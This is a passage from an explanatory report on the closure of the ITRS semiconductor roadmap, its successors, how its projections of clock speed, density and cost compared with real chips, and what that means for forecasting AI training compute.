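Different products needed different things from a transistor. According to HPCwire's summary of the final roadmap, chips for high-performance computing had to run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, while phone chips had to become faster and do more with the same energy and at the same cost. For networked sensors, the main aims were to reduce leakage current and variation between transistors. A table of targets based mainly on one standard processor could not set priorities for all of these products.

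Many products did not need the newest node. In the third quarter of 2016, TSMC still earned about 10% of its sales from processes introduced around the turn of the century. Kressel observes in a chapter for the OECD that the most advanced chips now make economic sense only where volumes are very high or performance matters most, as in phones and cloud computing.

IEEE's history gives the changing market as the reason for the reorganisation, and the new structure supports that explanation. The changing market is a less convincing reason for the closure, because ITRS 2.0 was an attempt to deal with it and the SIA withdrew anyway. Perhaps a roadmap that started from phones and data centres was less useful to the chipmakers who were paying for it.

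### How the causes fit together

Rising costs pushed firms out of leading-edge manufacturing. They also made specialised chips more attractive, because customers could no longer count on the next node to make a standard chip much better or cheaper. Khan points out that a better chip for one application helps only the firms with that application, not the whole industry as a better transistor does. As more of the gains came from specialised designs, there was less shared research to plan.

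Consolidation was probably the most direct cause of the decision to end the ITRS. It left fewer companies with a reason to pay for a shared roadmap, and the largest of them had other ways to coordinate with suppliers. The SIA's press release does not mention consolidation, so this is an inference from the timing and from the SIA's reported remark about participation.

None of this means that Moore's law ended with the ITRS. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) said the industry had finally recognised that the law was "about to die", but its evidence was the final ITRS report's prediction about transistor size. The report's editors insisted that Moore's law would continue, and complained of "alarmist publications" that mistook the end of one scaling method for the end of progress. They had spent years planning for that progress, so their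 confidence is not strong evidence either. The two-year cycle broke down while the ITRS was still running, and new nodes kept arriving after it closed.

Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that chipmakers now introduce a new generation about every three years, with smaller improvements in between. A common measure of density is the height of a standard cell (a ready-made block of logic) multiplied by the spacing between transistor gates. According to the article, imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the leading firms, projects that this area will fall from about 6,300 square nanometres for today's 2-nanometre class to 1,950 in 2038. Each generation would cut it by 18–27%, whereas a node once cut it by half. At that rate, density would double about every seven years.

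### What replaced the ITRS

The most direct successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which IEEE launched in May 2016 under Paolo Gargini, the long-time leader of the ITRS. It kept the 15-year horizon and much of the subject matter, but added computer architecture and applications. The latest version in IEEE's list of editions, *IRDS™ Roadmap*, is a 2025 Update. The last full edition is for 2024, although its chapter on measurement, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems TM 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), is dated July 2025.

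IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) lists a Japanese roadmap committee, Europe's SINANO Institute and several IEEE societies among its partners. Chipmakers and toolmakers contributed to the work on factories' environmental effects. But the summary lists no partner organisation in South Korea or Taiwan, home to Samsung and TSMC, although industry associations from both had sponsored the ITRS. IEEE has reported that Europe, Japan and the US adopted the 2023 update as a reference document. IEEE societies and SEMI sponsor a separate Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap, which continues the ITRS's work on combining different components in one package.

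In the United States, the SIA and the SRC turned to setting research priorities and published a Decadal Plan for Semiconductors in January 2021. The SRC followed it in October 2023 with a roadmap for Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) (Hadland, 2023, *New Roadmap Identifies Critical Semiconductor Research Priorities*, SIA). The government funded the work, starting with a $300,000 award from NIST in April 2022 (*SRC publishes microelectronics and advanced packaging roadmap*, Silicon Semiconductor).

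*New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2024) argues that MAPT was badly needed, writing that the end of the ITRS "left a void" and led to years of disjointed efforts. These researchers were promoting a roadmap they had helped write, and the IRDS had existed since 2016. Still, their complaint suggests that they did not think the IRDS had taken over the ITRS's coordinating role.

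The latest version, MAPT 2.0, came out in October 2025 and is still online. It drew on more than 370 experts from 132 companies, universities and government bodies. Semiconductor Research Corporation's *SRC Releases MAPT Roadmap 2.0 to Guide the Next Era* presents it as a step towards another roadmap, for SMART USA, an SRC-run institute developing computer simulations of chip manufacturing. The institute was to receive $285 million in federal funding, but by 17 December 2025 NIST had terminated its backing. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two Democrats on the House science committee, wrote to ask why.

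Imec comes closest to the ITRS as a place where the leading firms meet. Its partners include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia, AMD and ASML, but they don't all follow its roadmap. Imec expects manufacturers to adopt High-NA EUV, a more precise form of EUV lithography, in 2028 with the generation it calls A14. Intel plans to do so, but TSMC does not.

The dates that matter most to customers now come from the manufacturers. TSMC presents its roadmap at an annual symposium, and Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2025* (2025) describes the most recent update. Customers learn from these presentations which processes they will be able to buy and when. A manufacturer has much less reason to publish unsolved problems, which the ITRS marked in red.

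## Projections against results, and what they mean for forecasting compute

The roadmaps gave a year for every number, so their projections can be checked against what chipmakers achieved. Khan compared the editions from 1992 to 2001 with data on real processors. Transistor gates got shorter sooner than any of those editions had projected. Chip size and clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) levelled off much earlier than projected.

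The 2003 edition makes a good test because its tables run to 2018. The table below compares some of the projections for high-performance processors in ITRS (2003) with chips on sale in 2017 and 2018. The last column uses manufacturers' figures, except for the Apple chip's area, which comes from an outside measurement.

| Quantity | 2003 | Projected for 2018 | Actual, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (GHz) | 2.98 | 53.2 | 5.0 (Intel Core i9-9900K, peak) |
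| Gate length (nanometres) | 45 | 7 | 18–20 (Intel) |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 1.4 | 45 | 26 (Nvidia V100), 83 (Apple A12) |
| Chip area (mm²) | 310 | 310 | 815 (V100), 83 (A12) |
| Maximum power (watts) | 149 | 300 | 95 (i9-9900K, rated), 300 (V100) |
| Wafer diameter (millimetres) | 300 | 450 | 300 |

The density projection was about right, while the clock speed was too high by a factor of more than ten.

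### Density and gate length

Two errors in the density projection partly cancelled out. The editors expected the three-year node cycle to return, but firms continued to introduce nodes roughly every two years until 2014. The editors also assumed that each node would double the number of transistors in a given area, but the Intel figures that Flamm reports show the area per transistor falling by an average of 38% per node, rather than the 50% that doubling requires.

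Memory fell short more clearly. The 1992 DRAM targets implied that, after a sudden leap in cell design, each bit would take up only 5.8 squares of chip area in 2007, with each square's side equal to the feature size. The 2003 ITRS tables projected seven-square cells filling 63% of the chip in 2007, or about 11 squares per bit, which is roughly what the 1992 planners had wanted by 2004. The tables also moved the six-square cell to 2008, from 2003 in the previous edition.

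The roadmaps first projected gate lengths that were too long, then ones that were too short. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 1999 edition projected a gate length of 65 nanometres for 2005, and the 2001 edition cut this to 45 nanometres as printed and 32 after etching. But ITRS (2001) also projected 9 nanometres for 2016, when Intel's gates were still about 20 nanometres long. Very short gates don't shut off the current beneath them well, so engineers increased density mainly by packing transistors and wires closer together.

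Chip size levelled off for economic reasons. The 2003 ITRS held processors at 310 mm² in its projections to keep them affordable and limit their power use, and gave 704 mm² as the largest area that manufacturers could afford to print in one exposure. Nvidia's V100, a processor for AI and scientific computing, was larger than that because its buyers were willing to pay for a chip that would have been too expensive for a desktop computer.

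### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about three decades, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If a new node multiplies every dimension and the voltage by 0.7, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and voltage squared to 0.49, while frequency can rise to 1.43 times its old value (1 ÷ 0.7). Power per transistor is proportional to the product of these three, so it is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49, of what it was. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. If the voltage stays the same, so does power per transistor, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles.

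Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. To run at a lower voltage, a transistor must also switch on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when off. The ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), the last edition's chapter on transistor scaling, gives the fundamental limit as a change of about 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. At that limit, lowering the switching point by 60 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold. Intel's 14-nanometre transistors needed about 65 millivolts, by the company's own account as cited by Khan, so there was almost no room left to improve.

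The clock projections did not account for this. In the 2003 table, projected clock speed rises by 17% a year from 2007 to 2018, the same rate at which the 2001 editors expected individual transistors to get faster. In effect, the table converts all of the gain in transistor speed into clock speed.

Other rows of the same table show why that could not work. Between 2003 and 2018, the number of transistors on a chip is projected to rise 32-fold and the clock speed 18-fold. Voltage falls from 1.2 to 0.7 volts, which multiplies power by 0.34. If capacitance per transistor shrinks in line with feature size, to 0.18 of its old value, power use rises about 35-fold, but in the table it only doubles. Power would have to be cut by a further factor of about 17, for instance by leaving most of the chip idle at any moment.

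The 2001 ITRS warned that processors would exceed the power limits of their packages by 25 times within 15 years, and left it to chip designers to keep them within those limits. Designers did so largely by giving up on faster clocks. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. It also notes that roadmaps had once projected 10 GHz for processors at the 45-nanometre node, which in practice ran at 3–4 GHz. Even in 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 GHz.

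Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. This helps only when programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time, and many tasks don't divide well. Tom Conte, an IEEE computing leader quoted by HPCwire, said that since 2005 "we've been getting more transistors but they're really not all that much better". The arithmetic in AI training does divide well, which is one reason it suits chips with thousands of simple units running at modest speeds.

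The clock-speed miss was partly a result of how the roadmap set its targets. The 2001 ITRS states that the overall tables supplied a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. Used as forecasts, those numbers are therefore likely to lean towards continuing the historical trend, as the organisers intended.

### Limits that moved

The warnings in the roadmaps were too pessimistic. The 1999 edition warned that a "100 nm Wall" could block further scaling by 2005, and in 2001 the editors said the industry might reach it as early as 2003. But manufacturers were producing 90-nanometre chips in 2003 and 65-nanometre ones in 2005.

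Lithography followed the same pattern. The 2001 editors expected optical methods to fall short from the 45-nanometre node onwards. The standard diffraction limit seemed even stricter. By Markov's figures, 193-nanometre light should not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres (193 ÷ 2.8). Engineers got round this by changing the angle of the light and distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. With several exposures per layer, they used 193-nanometre light down to the 14-nanometre node and beyond. EUV did not enter volume production until 2019.

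These warnings were meant to get people to work on the problems, so a predicted barrier that disappears may be a sign that the roadmap was useful. But the warnings are a poor basis for predicting when progress will stop.

The best-known prediction of 2001 was that CMOS scaling "as it is known today" would end by 2016, at a gate length of 9 nanometres. It was correct if the qualification is taken seriously, because by 2016 the leading manufacturers had replaced the flat transistor of 2001 with one whose channel is a raised fin, which the gate can control from three sides. They had also changed the materials of the gate and its insulator.

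The 2001 ITRS predicted these changes more accurately than their dates. It projected that new insulators would be needed around 2005, first in low-power chips, but Intel introduced them in 2007 in high-performance processors. It also projected that fin transistors might arrive by about 2007, but Intel brought them to market in 2012. Chips with these changes still used CMOS. Khan counts more than 20 other logic technologies that later editions considered as possible successors to CMOS, and none has replaced it.

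### Chips since 2016

In the final edition, the organisers again predicted that transistors would stop shrinking. According to MIT Technology Review, they expected that making silicon transistors smaller would no longer be economic after 2021. Fudzilla reported that the previous edition had projected that gate length would shrink until at least 2028. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) noted that the analysis still projected increasing density, through transistors stacked in layers. The final edition was also inconsistent, since the text of its chapter on scaling projected gates shorter than 10 nanometres after 2023.

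Gates have kept shrinking, but very slowly. Intel's were about 20 nanometres long in 2016, and the 2022 edition of the IRDS, the ITRS's successor, put gate length at 16 nanometres for 2022 and 14 for 2025. The final ITRS projected that transistors with the gate wrapped all the way around the channel would arrive around 2019. Samsung began producing them in 2022 and TSMC in late 2025. No manufacturer yet sells processors with transistors stacked on top of one another.

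Density can rise even while features get larger, as it did in flash memory. In 2013 manufacturers introduced flash chips with cells stacked in many layers. The 2015 ITRS chapter acknowledged that, contrary to the roadmap's 2011 projection, manufacturers started with larger cells and compensated for their size by adding more layers.

Processor density is still growing, but more slowly than it used to. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 26 million transistors per square millimetre and its H100 of 2022 had 98 million, a doubling about every 2.6 years. The imec projections described earlier imply that density will now double only about every seven years.

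Node names hide this slowdown. In the 2001 and 2003 editions, a node's name was the half-pitch of DRAM wiring, which engineers could measure. Manufacturers later kept reducing the number in the name by about 30% per generation, whether or not any dimension had shrunk that much. By imec's figures, a standard cell one gate-spacing wide in today's "2-nanometre" class has the same area as a square 79 nanometres on a side. A forecaster who calculates density from the names would conclude that it doubles every generation, much faster than imec expects.

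Cost has done worse than density. The 2003 tables projected that the cost of a transistor would fall by 29% a year. By 2015 the ITRS target for a new node was to halve the area while adding no more than 25% to the cost of a wafer. Meeting that target would make an equivalent chip about 37% cheaper at each node (1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625), or 15–21% cheaper a year with a new node every two to three years.

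Manufacturers seem to have missed even the easier target. In December 2023 Milind Shah of Google told IEDM, the industry's main conference on transistors, that the cost per transistor had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre node. This agrees with the earlier conference data that Khan reports. Imec expects area reductions of only 18–27% per generation, so transistors will get cheaper only if the cost of a wafer rises by less than about 22–37% per generation.

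### How much of training compute the roadmaps covered

The total number of operations used to train an AI model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second will perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

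The roadmaps did not project how many chips a company would buy, how long it would run them or how well its software would use them. They covered only part of the second factor. The 2003 ITRS divided a processor's speed into clock frequency and the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle. It set targets for clock frequency and left instructions per cycle to chip architects.

Nvidia's specifications show how much that leaves out. Its P100 chip of 2016 could perform 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 could perform 989 trillion, about 47 times as many. The H100 has 5.2 times as many transistors, because density rose 3.9-fold and the chip is a third larger. Its clock runs about 1.24 times as fast. The additional transistors and faster clock together account for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 7.2 comes from using the transistors differently, mainly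 in circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. Density, the roadmaps' main focus, contributed only a little over a third of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The H100 also uses up to 700 watts, more than twice the maximum in the 2003 tables.

A forecast of chip performance based on transistor size alone can therefore be wrong even if it gets transistor size right. *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2022) fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the improvement in performance. The paper assumed that transistors cannot shrink beyond roughly the size of a silicon atom, and predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ single-precision operations a second.

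It is too early to say whether the forecast's dates are right. But its ceiling applies to 32-bit arithmetic, and AI developers have moved to shorter number formats that need less circuitry. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs just under 10¹⁴ operations a second at 32 bits but more than 2 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits, so the upper end of the forecast is already too low by a factor of two as a limit on AI chips. The input data are also a problem, because databases of graphics processors generally record the node name as the transistor size. Extrapolating that number down to the width of an atom does not tell us when a physical dimension will be that small.

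### Ten years of growth

If density doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 32 in ten years. Training compute has been growing far faster. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, Epoch AI, 2024) bases the estimate in its title on models released since 2010. Even fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about a million in ten years (4¹⁰), which leaves a factor of roughly 33,000 to come from sources other than density.

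Much of the growth in training compute has come from spending. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Chips improved more slowly. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) estimated that performance in a given number format doubled every 2.3 years, or about 35% a year. These estimates depend on public information about training runs. Compute is also only one source of better models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

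At these rates, a slowdown in density matters little at first. If density doubles every seven years instead of every two, it grows by a factor of 2.7 in a decade instead of 32. Training compute growing fourfold a year would make up that 12-fold difference in less than two years.

That comparison holds only while spending keeps growing, and spending can't grow at the recent rate for long. A training run budget of $100 million today would exceed $600 billion after ten years of 2.4-fold annual growth. Once budgets grow more slowly, better chips will have to provide a larger share of any further growth in compute, and the slowdown in density will matter much more.
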